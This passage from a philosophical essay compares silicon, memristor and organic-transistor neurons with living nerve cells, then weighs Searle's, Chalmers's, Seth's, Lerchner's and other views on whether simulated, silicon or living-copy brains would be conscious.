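| Constant k | 0.5 pA/mV² | 0.0005 pA/mV² | 0.0005 pA/mV² |
| Unit of time, C/(kD) | 10 ms | 10 ms | 0.1 ms |
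| Unit of current, kD² | 200 pA | 20 pA | 20 pA |
| Input current I | 100 pA | 10 pA | 10 pA |
| Input in its own units, i | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cell, the slow chip and the fast chip all obey dx/ds = x(x − 1) + 0.5. Since x(x − 1) is never less than −0.25, the right side is always positive, and x climbs from rest into a spike. It reaches 4.75 after about 4.5 units of time. At that point, after 45 milliseconds, the cell's voltage is 95 millivolts above rest and the slow chip's is 950 millivolts above rest. The fast chip reaches 950 millivolts above rest in 0.45 milliseconds. If the constant term i were below 0.25 instead of 0.5, none of them would fire from rest.

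By the governing-equations criterion, the difference in scale doesn't count against the chips. But the shared equation leaves out noise, which doesn't always scale with the other quantities. The random motion of charges makes the voltage on any capacitor jitter, and Sourikopoulos and colleagues note that the jitter grows as the capacitance shrinks. At room temperature it is about 0.03 percent of D for the cell and the slow chip, but 0.3 percent for the fast chip. A living cell also has other sources of noise, such as channels that open and close at random.

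Engineers can also build a chip that works at a cell's own voltages. Sourikopoulos and colleagues used a 200-millivolt supply and a membrane capacitor of only 50 femtofarads, thousands of times smaller than a typical cell's. They compared the circuit's response with that of a detailed mathematical model of a neuron. Both fired three times during a ten-millisecond stimulus, the model at 1.6, 5.0 and 8.3 milliseconds and the circuit at 1.8, 5.8 and 9.8. The model's spikes shrank from 116 to 100 millivolts, while the circuit's stayed at 121. The researchers attribute the constant height to the circuit's design, which follows equations with two variables instead of the model's four. A circuit that runs at a cell's voltages can therefore still follow equations that get some of the cell's behavior wrong.

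### A digital simulation of the same cell

A computer that solves the equations of a silicon neuron can produce the same voltage trace as the chip, and Abu-Hassan and colleagues treated the two as interchangeable for predicting what a cell would do. Only the chip has a membrane voltage that an engineer could track with a voltmeter, because the computer calculates the solution to the equations but its own physical behavior doesn't follow them.

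The difference in power consumption comes partly from this. The chip charges and discharges a few capacitors for each spike, while the computer has to calculate every variable at every small time step, moving numbers between memory and processor. But efficiency isn't one of the three criteria, and making the computer more efficient would not give it a membrane potential.

A programmer can add calcium, sodium and potassium concentrations to a digital simulation by writing a few more equations, whereas an engineer may have to design a new chip. The simulation can therefore cover much more of a cell's chemistry than a silicon neuron does, but it doesn't duplicate that chemistry any more than the chip does.

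### Memristors and soft transistors

Some recent artificial neurons do contain moving ions. Many of them use a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In a diffusive memristor, metal ions drift together under a voltage and form a thin conducting thread, which dissolves when the voltage drops. Paired with a capacitor, the memristor can fire. The capacitor charges until the memristor suddenly conducts, then discharges through it. The neon lamp in an early model of the heartbeat fired in much the same way.

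Earlier memristors typically needed between 0.2 and 2 volts to switch. In *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (2020), Fu, Liu and colleagues used protein wires from the bacterium *Geobacter sulfurreducens* to make one that switches at the voltages of living cells. Silver ions move inside it. The artificial neurons in *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (2025) match living ones in voltage and in the energy and timing of their spikes, and chemicals around them can change how they fire.

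*Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* (2025) compares neurons built from diffusive memristors with recordings from the sensory, premotor and motor cortex of monkeys. With different settings, a single device could fire like several types of cortical neuron. Matching spike patterns are weak evidence about mechanism, however. The thread in a memristor forms and dissolves, while a neuron balances several currents through separate channels.

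Other devices use organic electrochemical transistors, which contain a soft polymer in contact with a salty fluid. Ions from the fluid enter the polymer and change how well it conducts. *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications* (2026), a review, sorts the neurons engineers have built from these transistors into four types. Some only add up their input and fire at a threshold, some rely on one strongly nonlinear component, some imitate the conductances of separate ion channels, and some need just one transistor. *Single-transistor organic electrochemical neurons* (2025) describes an example of the last type.

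Circuits that imitate individual ion channels most closely resemble Mahowald and Douglas's chip. *Ion-tunable antiambipolarity in mixed ion–electron conducting polymers enables biorealistic organic electrochemical neurons* (2023) describes one with counterparts for the fast sodium channel and the delayed potassium channel. Ions in the fluid can also tune its firing, which isn't possible with purely electronic neurons. According to *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications*, another 2026 review, organic neurons are promising for connecting to living tissue because they are chemically sensitive in this way and made of soft materials.

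Dopamine, a neurotransmitter, can control an organic transistor too. *Dopamine‐Mediated Analog Control of Electrochromic Reactions Through Organic Electrochemical Transistor* (D'Altri, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in which dopamine loses electrons at the transistor's gate, and the resulting voltage change drives a color-changing material. The circuit acts as a sensor and a controller, but it doesn't fire spikes. In a neuron, dopamine instead fits into a receptor and sets off a chain of reactions.

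### Equations, quantities and powers

Silicon neurons meet even the strict reading of the governing-equations criterion, within a tolerance. The chip's equations are not exactly Hodgkin and Huxley's. In the 2019 design, the sodium current isn't proportional to the voltage's distance from E_Na, and each gate delays the voltage before applying a threshold to it, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley's gates apply the threshold first. Abu-Hassan and colleagues point out that both sets of equations only approximate the cell's exact ones, which nobody knows. The criterion therefore requires both the cell and the circuit to stay close enough to a common model. How close they must be depends on whether we care about the average voltage or the timing of each spike.

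Under the physical-quantities criterion, whether a silicon neuron duplicates a cell or only simulates it depends on which quantities are counted. Voltage, current and stored charge vary in a silicon neuron as they do in a cell, but the concentrations of sodium, potassium and calcium do not. The membrane equation partly hides this difference because it includes E_Na and E_K for both, although the cell's values result from the ion concentrations on either side of its membrane and the chip's come from a power supply. Similarly, the voltage in the calcium circuit rises and falls as the amount of calcium would, but no calcium enters or leaves.

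The causal-powers criterion gives the same split. At the electrical grain, a silicon neuron can add up incoming currents, fire, slow down under steady stimulation and, through an electrode, make a living neuron fire. At the chemical grain it can do very little, since it releases no transmitter and takes up no sugar. It also doesn't respond to chemicals that affect a neuron, such as tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish. A tiny dose blocks sodium channels and silences most nerve cells but would have no effect on the chip's sodium transistor.

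The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Brinz quotes, argues that a perfect input–output equivalent of a neuron "would have to be something more like a duplicate." The tetrodotoxin example supports this, because a device that gives the right outputs for every chemical that can reach a neuron needs parts that react to those chemicals as the cell's parts do. A silicon neuron may come close if only currents count as inputs. Its defenders can reasonably reply that nobody needs an artificial neuron to be vulnerable to poison, but some ordinary signals in the brain are also chemical.

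### Brinz's six conditions

Brinz works out what a duplicate of a whole brain would require relative to Izhikevich and Edelman's model. That model has two equations for each neuron and four for each synapse. The synapse equations track the synapse's strength, its conductance, the concentration of dopamine and the activity of an enzyme involved in learning. From the model and its interpretation, Brinz derives six necessary conditions:

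1. The system contains vast numbers of objects with a neuron's capacitance, potential and current, and vast numbers with the properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like objects have spiking potentials.
3. Their dynamics depend on the transport of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes mediate the action of the synapse-like objects.
5. The synapse-like objects have both short-term and long-term plasticity, which means that use changes their strength briefly or lastingly.
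6. The objects have the right connections to one another.

Brinz thinks that existing technologies meet each condition separately, with the possible exception of the sixth, but that no single device comes close to meeting them all. For large numbers, Brinz points to SpiNNaker2, a system with up to 10 million hardware "neurons," and for spiking, to Mahowald and Douglas's chip. The other examples are a device by Agarwal and colleagues for ion transport, the organic synapse by Keene and colleagues for dopamine, and memristors for plasticity.

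Some of these examples are doubtful. The paper that Brinz cites for SpiNNaker2 describes a brain simulation system with 10 million processor cores. A core is a small digital computer, and no part of it has a neuron's potential or capacitance. By Brinz's argument against digital simulations, this system has the numbers but not the right objects, so it doesn't meet the first condition. The synapse by Keene and colleagues responds to dopamine, but the fourth condition also mentions enzymes.

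Analog chips build neurons as physical circuits, but they have far fewer of them than large simulations do. *A reconfigurable on-line learning spiking neuromorphic processor* (2015) describes a chip with 256 silicon neurons and 128K synapses, or 512 synapses per neuron. Izhikevich and Edelman's model has nearly the same ratio, with half a billion synapses for a million neurons, but about 4,000 times as many neurons. The chip's synapses change with use, so it goes some way toward meeting the fifth condition as well as the second. Its neurons have separate blocks for sodium, potassium and leak, but only electrons and the positive charges called holes move in them.

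Duplicating the brain's computation requires much less than duplicating its biology, because a model of an artificial neural network doesn't specify ions or dopamine. Brinz argues that analog chips with memristors as synapses could duplicate such a network on a small scale, because a memristor's resistance can vary in proportion to a weight.

### Whether ion transport is relevant

The third condition excludes every ordinary silicon neuron, so its source matters. Izhikevich and Edelman's model has a variable for dopamine concentration, which gives a clear reason to require dopamine, but it has none for the concentration of sodium or potassium. Izhikevich and Edelman call their model phenomenological, meaning it describes a neuron's behavior without proposing particular causes. Brinz acknowledges this, but reasons that the neuron equations are a simplified version of Hodgkin and Huxley's, so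 we can interpret them by the same processes: the opening and closing of channels, the gradients that pumps maintain, and the electrical properties of the membrane.

This is a natural interpretation of a model of the brain, but the equations don't require it. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind for the changes in permeability. The equations also depend little on which ion is involved. Sourikopoulos and colleagues based their circuit on the Morris–Lecar equations, which describe a barnacle's muscle fiber, where calcium causes the voltage to rise. To make the equations fit a neuron, they wrote sodium in place of calcium.

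Living nerves tolerate some substitution as well. If an experimenter replaces the sodium around a nerve fiber with lithium, the fiber can still fire, because lithium passes through sodium channels almost as easily. But the cell's pumps are bad at removing lithium, so it builds up inside. The choice of ion therefore matters much more for keeping the cell working than for producing a single spike.

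Students had to light each candle on the chessboard, whereas nobody has to intervene in a silicon neuron. This difference matters to anyone who defends the third condition by comparing the two. In a silicon neuron, the voltage itself controls the currents, and the currents change the voltage. A spike in a cell arises through the same feedback, if we describe the cell at the electrical grain.

This description leaves out some effects of ions. When neurons fire intensely, potassium accumulates in the narrow spaces between them. If the concentration outside rises from 4 to 12 millimoles per liter while the inside stays at 140, E_K moves from about −95 to −66 millivolts. The surrounding cells then fire more easily, which can contribute to a seizure. A chip with a fixed supply voltage in place of E_K would not reproduce this shift. An engineer could add a capacitor whose voltage represents the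 potassium outside, as Mahowald and Douglas did for calcium. Other chips could respond to that voltage, but a neighboring living neuron could not, because it responds to potassium.

Ion transport matters if the process we want to duplicate includes ions' effects on chemistry or on neighboring living cells. If the process is only spiking, Brinz's requirement comes from how the model is interpreted, and an equally accurate electrical model doesn't have that requirement.

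The requirement for ion transport also needs more precise wording. A diffusive memristor literally depends on ion transport, but its silver ions build and dissolve a metal thread rather than cross a membrane down a gradient that pumps maintain. *Microfluidic Neurons, a New Way in Neuromorphic Engineering?* (2016) proposes something closer to a cell, with ions moving through fluid-filled channels. Even there, the ions would have to move in response to the voltage they create. If an outside controller opened the channels on a schedule, the device would have the right ions but would repeat the problem with the candles. *Redox-Regulated Nonvolatility Switching in Single-Nanopipette Memory Diodes* (2026) reports a memory element in a single nanopipette, a tube with an extremely fine tip, but this is a component and not a neuron.

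The table shows whether each type of device duplicates spiking or only simulates it, when spiking is treated as a process of voltages and currents. "Electrical" means a device can receive and deliver current as a neuron does.

| Device | Governing equations | Physical quantities | Causal powers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation of a neuron | computes them in code | none of the cell's | predicts spikes, but needs added hardware to deliver current | simulation |
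| Silicon neuron of 1991 | close to the cell's | voltage and current, no ions | electrical | duplicates spiking, simulates calcium |
| Solid-state neuron of 2019 | close in voltage, less so in spike timing | voltage and current, no ions | electrical | duplicates spiking within a wide margin |
| Low-energy neuron of 2017 | a two-variable approximation | voltage at the cell's own scale, current, no ions | electrical | duplicates spiking in less detail |
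| Learning chip of 2015 | simplified, with changing synapses | voltage and current, no ions | electrical, and changes with use | duplicates a small, simplified network |
| Diffusive-memristor neuron | charging and sudden discharge, without separate ion currents | voltage, current and silver ions | electrical, with some chemical control in the 2025 version | duplicates firing patterns, not the channel mechanism |
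| Organic neuron of 2023 | approximates sodium and potassium channels | voltage, current and ions in a polymer | electrical, and responds to ions | duplicates spiking and a little of the cell's chemical sensitivity |

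## A brain replaced neuron by neuron

A silicon neuron can duplicate a nerve cell's spiking while leaving out nearly all of its chemistry. Whether a brain made entirely of such circuits would duplicate a mind depends on which of the brain's processes a mind requires. Nobody can measure understanding or pain the way a doctor measures blood flow, so philosophers have mostly relied on thought experiments and, more recently, on theories of consciousness.

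Suppose that three reproductions of one person's brain control a body equally well. The first is a digital simulation, in which an ordinary computer calculates the activity of every neuron. The second is a silicon network, in which each neuron has its own analog circuit and wires connect the circuits as synapses connect the cells. The third is a living copy, made of laboratory-grown human nerve cells with the same connections as the original.

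### Searle's water pipes

Some of Searle's critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker while she understands a story. They asked whether we could deny that a machine running this program understands the story without also denying that she does. Searle thought this an odd reply for supporters of strong AI, whose basic idea was that we can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works.

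Searle answered with a system of water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons, the example that Cole's story about Otto was meant to challenge. When Chinese symbols arrive, a man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close, and eventually the right Chinese answer comes out. Searle rejected the idea that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, arguing that the man could memorize the whole system and do all the "firings" in his imagination without knowing any Chinese.

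Searle concluded that the pipes share the formal structure of the neuron firings but lack the brain's power to produce mental states. The pipes also lack some of the brain's causal structure. One neuron's spike helps make the next neuron fire, but opening one valve has no effect on the next. The man has to turn each valve himself, just as a student had to light each candle on the chessboard. Pipes in which water pressure opened each valve would be more like the row of matches. Searle would have rejected those too, because he called water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff" to have a mind.

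As in Otto's case, the man would be far too slow. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons fired just once a second, and he turned one valve a second, he would need about 2,700 years to reproduce one second of the speaker's thinking.

### Photosynthesis without chlorophyll

Searle's comparison with photosynthesis without chlorophyll leaves room for minds made of other materials, and he allowed that Martians might have them.

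Biologists can investigate photosynthesis because they know what it accomplishes. Some salt-loving microbes capture light with a purple protein instead of chlorophyll. The protein pumps hydrogen ions out of the cell, and the cell uses their flow back in to make chemical fuel. Unlike plants, the microbes don't use this energy to build sugar from carbon dioxide. Whether they photosynthesize therefore depends on whether photosynthesis means only storing energy from light or also making sugar, and biologists can test for either.

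Searle gave no comparable description of what a brain does to produce a mind. He wrote that any mechanism capable of producing one must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and called this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce minds. The phrase "causal powers" therefore refers to whatever enables a brain to produce a mind, without specifying what that is.

Dennett and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected to this gap. Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the cells of someone's brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He argued that, on Searle's view, the person would probably go on talking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Dennett pointed out that, for Searle, a machine could have all the brain's power to control a body and still lack its power to produce a mind. Searle had not explained what this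 extra power was or how anyone could detect it.

We can know that something has a power without knowing how it works. People used willow bark to relieve pain long before chemists identified the active ingredient. But they could test another plant by giving it to someone with a headache. Without such a test or a known ingredient, we can't use the causal-powers criterion to determine whether silicon would work or to rule out water pipes. Searle's confidence that pipes wouldn't work therefore doesn't fit well with his view that the question is empirical.

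### The replacement argument

Godfrey-Smith (2023) suggests that Pylyshyn may have been the first to give an argument based on replacing neurons, and credits Chalmers with developing it in detail. Chalmers uses it in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) to argue that two systems with the same functional organization have the same conscious experiences. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

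Functional organization here is essentially causal topology, the pattern of causal interactions among a system's parts, described at the level of neurons or whatever level determines behavior. To have the same experiences, the two systems must also be in corresponding states. Otherwise, a person who is awake would have to share the experiences of a sleeping twin with the same organization.

The first version of the argument goes as follows:

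1. Suppose that a silicon system called Robot has the same functional organization as a conscious person but no experience at all.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny sensors turn the arriving electrical signals and ions into digital code, the chip computes a response, and other devices turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals.
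3. The surgeons replace a neighboring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they no longer need the sensors and chemical outputs between them.
4. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. The functional organization stays the same throughout, and the final system is essentially Robot.
5. The person was conscious at the start and Robot is not, so experience must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade over many.

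If conscious experience vanished suddenly during the replacement, swapping a single neuron for a chip could wipe out a whole field of experience. Surgeons could then turn the experience on and off by switching that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this very implausible because the known basic laws of nature contain no such jumps.

Chalmers tests the idea of gradual fading by imagining Joe, a half-replaced person at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, but if his experience has faded, he sees only a faint pink and a murky brown and hears only a distant rumble. He would then be rational, attentive and conscious, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers grants that people with some kinds of brain damage believe they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. He concludes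 that Joe's experience probably hasn't faded, and so that Robot is probably conscious.

In a 1992 book, Searle described a different outcome. As the chips replace her neurons, a patient realizes with horror that she is going blind. When the doctors hold up a red object, she wants to cry out that she can see nothing, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could produce this new horror. Her remaining neurons work just as they did when they supported ordinary thoughts, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips.

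### A switch between two circuits

Gradual replacement doesn't rule out that Robot sees blue where the person sees red. The intermediate people would see shades in between, and could still tell colors apart and judge correctly how vivid they were. Chalmers therefore has a second version of the argument. If the whole change from red to blue measures 100 on some scale of experience, and the replacement is divided into ten equal stages, at least one stage must cover 10 or more, which he takes to be enough for a person to notice.

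Surgeons now install the silicon circuit from that stage in the person's head, beside the neurons it could replace, with a switch between the two. When they flip the switch, her experience of an apple should change from red toward blue. But the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she has no new thought and says nothing unusual. The surgeons could flip it repeatedly, making the colors "dance" while she looked straight at the apple, and she would never notice. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

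Chalmers presents both arguments as showing what we must accept if we deny his principle, not as proof of it. How hard that is to accept depends on how closely we think experience and judgment must go together. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, then replacing the material will change it, whether or not the patient can tell. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person noticing. In well-known experiments, people have failed to notice large changes right in front of them. Those people were usually attending to something else, though, while Chalmers's patient can study the apple as long as she likes.

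The argument also assumes how finely a brain must be copied to preserve judgment, because it treats a neuron's contribution to judgment as its effect on other cells. If judging depends on something inside neurons that the chips lack, Joe may no longer judge that the uniforms are red, even though he still says so. Chalmers could reply that this makes judgment as mysterious as experience. But he can't cite Joe's words as evidence of what Joe judges without assuming that the chips preserved everything that matters for judging.

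### Chirimuuta's objection

The replacement argument works only if the chip gives the right response to every relevant input. Chirimuuta objected in 2024 that such a chip would have to be nearly a duplicate of the neuron, and this objection doesn't depend on exotic poisons such as pufferfish toxin.

Many of the brain's ordinary signals are chemical. One is nitric oxide, an example Seth takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao. This molecule passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron that could detect it only at the synapses would miss most of it, and one that could detect it everywhere would need an infeasible number of sensors. Seth also cites a study suggesting that some spikes protect neurons from a buildup of harmful forms of oxygen. A chip doesn't face this hazard, but it would need to track it to fire at the right times. The chip would also have to release transmitter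 for its living neighbors, so it would need to make the transmitter or be refilled regularly.

Chalmers has two replies. The first is that technical difficulty is irrelevant to the principle, just as a lack of space in the skull would be. The second is that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, then no silicon system has the brain's functional organization, and the principle has no implications for silicon systems. Mogensen similarly observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only systems made of neurons, glia and the like to have the organization that consciousness requires.

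This reply preserves the principle but makes the argument much less useful for judging real silicon neurons. The best of them only partly matched the timing of a living cell's spikes, even when injected current was the only input. Seth doubts that just imagining a perfect chip can teach us much about our world if there are good reasons to think nobody could build one.

Chirimuuta's objection is most serious for the brains in the middle of the series, where chips and living cells must exchange every chemical that matters. At the end of the series, no living cells remain to send or receive nitric oxide, so the network could represent nitric oxide with an electrical signal. An all-silicon brain might therefore be easier to build than a half-silicon one. But Chalmers's argument depends on the half-silicon brains, because Joe is one of them.

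### Cause and effect in the hardware

Integrated information theory measures how far a system, as a single whole, constrains its own past and future. Two lamps that copy each other once a second are a simple example. If the first is on and the second off, a second later the first must be off and the second on, so the pair's present state determines which of four possible states comes next. If we cut the wires and feed each lamp random signals instead, we can't predict either lamp's next state from its own present state. All of the constraint came from the pair as a whole. If each lamp had instead kept its own state from one second to the next, cutting the wires between them would have changed nothing. The theory's actual measure is more complicated, but it also compares a whole with its separated parts.

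A computer can simulate the lamps by storing two digits and swapping them. But, as in a simulated neural network, the cells that hold these digits affect each other only through a processor. Kanai and Ma report that Findlay and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to simple systems of on–off units and argued that a stored-program computer can match another system's function completely without having the same experience. On this account, any experience the computer has depends on the physical structure of cause and effect in its hardware, whatever program it runs.

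This is a causal-powers criterion that counts only the powers a system has over itself. A digital simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would fail it. A silicon network might pass, because its circuits act on one another through their own wires and the theory doesn't require living cells. The living copy should pass if its cells affect one another as the originals did.

Integrated information theory also has a rule for choosing the relevant scale, which most of its rivals lack. A system is conscious only at the scale where its integrated information is greatest. If that scale lies inside the neuron, among its molecules, then a silicon network that matches the brain only neuron by neuron could also fail to duplicate its consciousness.

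But the rule is one of the theory's postulates, and Findlay and colleagues' result doesn't test it. Kanai and Ma point out that treating individual hardware elements as the computer's units is a choice, since a unit could also be a combination of elements. They also don't assume that only one grain can be conscious. If several can, a simulation might support an experience at a coarse grain even though its transistors have a different structure at a finer one.

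### Structure that belongs to the system

Kanai and Ma place a category they call realization between simulation and duplication. It requires a system's own physical states to have the right causal organization. They illustrate this with a machine that has two stored digits, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the old value of y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise. The machine's output is x.

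If x starts at 1 and y at 0, and the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, the machine runs like this:

```
step    x   y   input   output
0       1   0   0       1
1       0   1   1       0
2       1   1   1       1
3       1   0   -       1
```

Engineers could build three devices that give these outputs. The first has one part for x and another for y, and updates both at every step. The second has a separate part for each digit at each step, so signals pass through it only once. The third is a table that lists the correct output for every series of inputs.

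The differences appear when an experimenter interferes with the devices. If she holds y at 0 in the first device, the outputs become 1, 0, 0 and 0. To get this result from the second device, she has to hold a series of parts at 0, one for each step. The table may have no part that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that the first device has the target's internal organization, while the second lacks the lasting loop and the table reproduces only the target's outward behavior. They leave open whether such a loop matters for consciousness.

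This comes closest to the governing-equations criterion, but it also requires the variables to be real, causally effective states of the system and to respond correctly to interference. Being digital doesn't disqualify a simulation, and whether a stored-program computer passes depends on how its hardware and running program are organized. The silicon network has a stronger case because each of its neurons is a separate physical part that an experimenter can stimulate or silence, but it fails if the relevant organization includes chemistry that the circuits leave out. The living copy passes if it matches the original's organization closely enough.

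Since no two brains match exactly, Kanai and Ma also give an approximate version. If the difference in experience is never more than L times the difference in organization, then systems with similar organization have similar experiences. For example, if L is 2 and the difference in organization is 0.03, the experiences can differ by at most 0.06. But calculating the 0.03 requires first deciding which variables count. If small molecular differences can greatly change experience, the comparison has to include them too.

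Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they haven't solved this problem, since the same system can have real, causally effective states at several grains and their conditions don't determine which one matters. They say this doesn't affect their main result, which is that if consciousness depends on organization at some grain, then two systems with the same organization at that grain are equally conscious. This is true, and they admit that it follows almost immediately from their definitions. But until someone specifies the grain, the result can't be used to decide whether any particular simulation or silicon brain is conscious.

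### Properties of living systems

Seth connects consciousness with life, which sets the level of detail a replacement neuron would have to reproduce. He defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He doesn't require life to be based on carbon.

One of Seth's reasons is that a brain has no clear division between hardware and software. Engineers design computers so that the exact voltage in a memory cell makes no difference to the program, as long as it is within the range for 0 or 1. In a neuron, spikes affect chemistry, chemistry affects growth, and growth changes later spikes. Seth says evolution leaves many such dependencies because it builds on whatever already exists.

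Seth also draws on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. An ordinary program is "immortal" in that it can outlast any particular machine, but keeping every 0 and 1 reliable enough for this takes energy. Chirimuuta notes that the brain already accounts for an estimated 20 percent of the body's resting metabolism. Seth argues that brains are too efficient to spend energy on that reliability as well, so any computation they do probably can't be separated from the tissue that does it.

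Some electronic circuits also depend on their material. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson configured chips using a process modeled on evolution. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of how their parts were positioned relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Depending on a particular material is therefore not enough to make something alive. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues more generally that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

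If consciousness depends on one of these shared properties, a silicon network might be conscious. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, so the silicon network is a more plausible candidate than the digital simulation. If consciousness requires metabolism, neither would be conscious. Silicon neurons don't repair themselves or use energy to keep themselves in existence. The living copy does both, though being alive may not be enough for consciousness.

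On this reading, Seth's view combines the physical-quantities and causal-powers criteria at the grain of the cell's metabolism. But his argument for that grain has a gap. A neuron needs metabolism to spike, but heart muscle also needs metabolism to beat, and a titanium disc can pump blood without it. The neuron's dependence on metabolism shows that it would be hard to build a silicon neuron that behaves exactly like a living one, but not that metabolism is part of the process that has to be duplicated. Seth could answer that we have seen metal pumps work without metabolism but have no such example for consciousness. That would be a good reason to doubt that a silicon brain would be conscious, but not to rule it out.

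*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* observes that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. Pylyshyn and Dennett made a similar complaint about Searle, although Seth gives more candidates for the missing property than Searle did.

Seth also describes a way to investigate the grain instead of assuming it. Researchers have developed measures of whether a high-level description is closed, meaning that finer details wouldn't improve its predictions. If adding chemistry to a complete record of spikes didn't improve predictions of future spikes, that would support treating the brain as a network of spikes. If it did, a silicon copy would have to reproduce the chemistry's influence. But these measures concern what the brain does next, so they would establish the right grain for consciousness only if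 experience depended on nothing finer than behavior does, which Chalmers accepts and Seth doesn't.

### Physical constitution and the mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that no program could produce consciousness, whichever theory of consciousness is correct. He works at Google DeepMind but says his findings don't represent the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

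A transistor can settle near 5 volts on its own, but Lerchner argues that treating every voltage in that region as the symbol 1 is a further step that requires an experiencing being, which he calls a mapmaker. The same series of voltages could represent a melody, the melody played backward, or a stream of stock prices, and nothing in the voltages favors one reading. He concludes that computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker and so can't create one.

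He answers the replacement argument by comparing neurons with hearts. Just as a mechanical heart pumps but releases no hormones, a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals leaves out its metabolism. In his view, Joe's experience fades because the surgeons have removed its physical basis, so the fading isn't mysterious.

This answer assumes that metabolism rather than the pattern of signals is the physical basis of experience, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't explain Joe's situation, since he would still describe bright uniforms even if his experience had gone. Lerchner would then have to accept either that Joe is badly mistaken or that he no longer judges anything. Chalmers's chips also respond to ions and produce chemical outputs, so they are not limited to electrical signals.

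The example of the melody shows that voltages don't by themselves mean notes or prices. But replacement arguments don't depend on what the signals mean to an outsider. A scientist could interpret the spikes in someone's brain as stock prices without affecting what the person feels. Kanai and Ma's requirement is one way to avoid needing the mapmaker, because it counts only differences that change how the system itself behaves, like those in the digital thermostat's stored number. *Computation Enables Action*, a critical reply to Lerchner, credits him with some clarifying concepts but rejects as absurd the claim that artificial consciousness is impossible. It argues that there is nothing magical about biological brains, even if we don't yet know how they produce consciousness.

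Lerchner extends his argument to analog neuromorphic chips. He says that as soon as someone identifies a pattern of charge as a "readout" or a "hidden state," a mapmaker has turned it into a symbol. But a neuroscientist who records a spike as a 1 labels a living neuron in the same way, and this doesn't change what the neuron does. So the fact that someone can label a physical state doesn't show that the state lacks the right physics. At most, the argument shows that labels wouldn't be what made a silicon network conscious.

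Lerchner accepts that a non-biological system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. A silicon network has real voltages and currents, so his view leaves open whether it is conscious, unless he adds that consciousness needs metabolism or something similar. He often writes as though it does, but his argument about symbols doesn't establish this. His requirement is closest to the physical-quantities criterion, together with the processes that connect those quantities, at a level of detail he doesn't fully specify.

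### Verdicts on three brains

The table applies each view to the three imaginary brains. Some of the verdicts are inferences, since not every author discusses all three.

| View | Closest criterion | Grain | Digital simulation | Silicon network | Living copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | causal powers | not specified | not conscious because of its program | an open empirical question | conscious if sufficiently like a brain |
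| Chalmers | governing equations on the loose reading, with matching parts | neurons, or possibly coarser | conscious if it preserves the organization | conscious on the same condition | conscious on the same condition |
| Integrated information theory | causal powers over itself | where integrated information is greatest | not conscious as the brain is, on an ordinary computer | possibly conscious | conscious if its causal structure matches |
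| Kanai and Ma | governing equations, obeyed by the system's own states | left open | depends on how the machine is organized | depends on whether the missing chemistry matters | conscious if its organization matches |
| Seth | physical quantities and causal powers of living things | metabolism, on the strict reading | very unlikely | unlikely, but more plausible than the simulation | plausibly conscious |
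| Lerchner | physical quantities and the processes linking them | not fully specified | not conscious because of its program | not conscious because of its computation | conscious if it has the right constitution |

Chalmers imagines that surgeons might one day install his switch in a real person. He predicts she would report a constant shade of red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But if the silicon circuit sends the same signals as the neurons, she will give the same report even if her experience has changed. Seth and Lerchner could therefore accept the result without changing their minds. If she did report a change, the circuit must have failed to reproduce something the rest of her brain responds to. The experiment could help engineers find the grain they need to match to keep her behavior the same.
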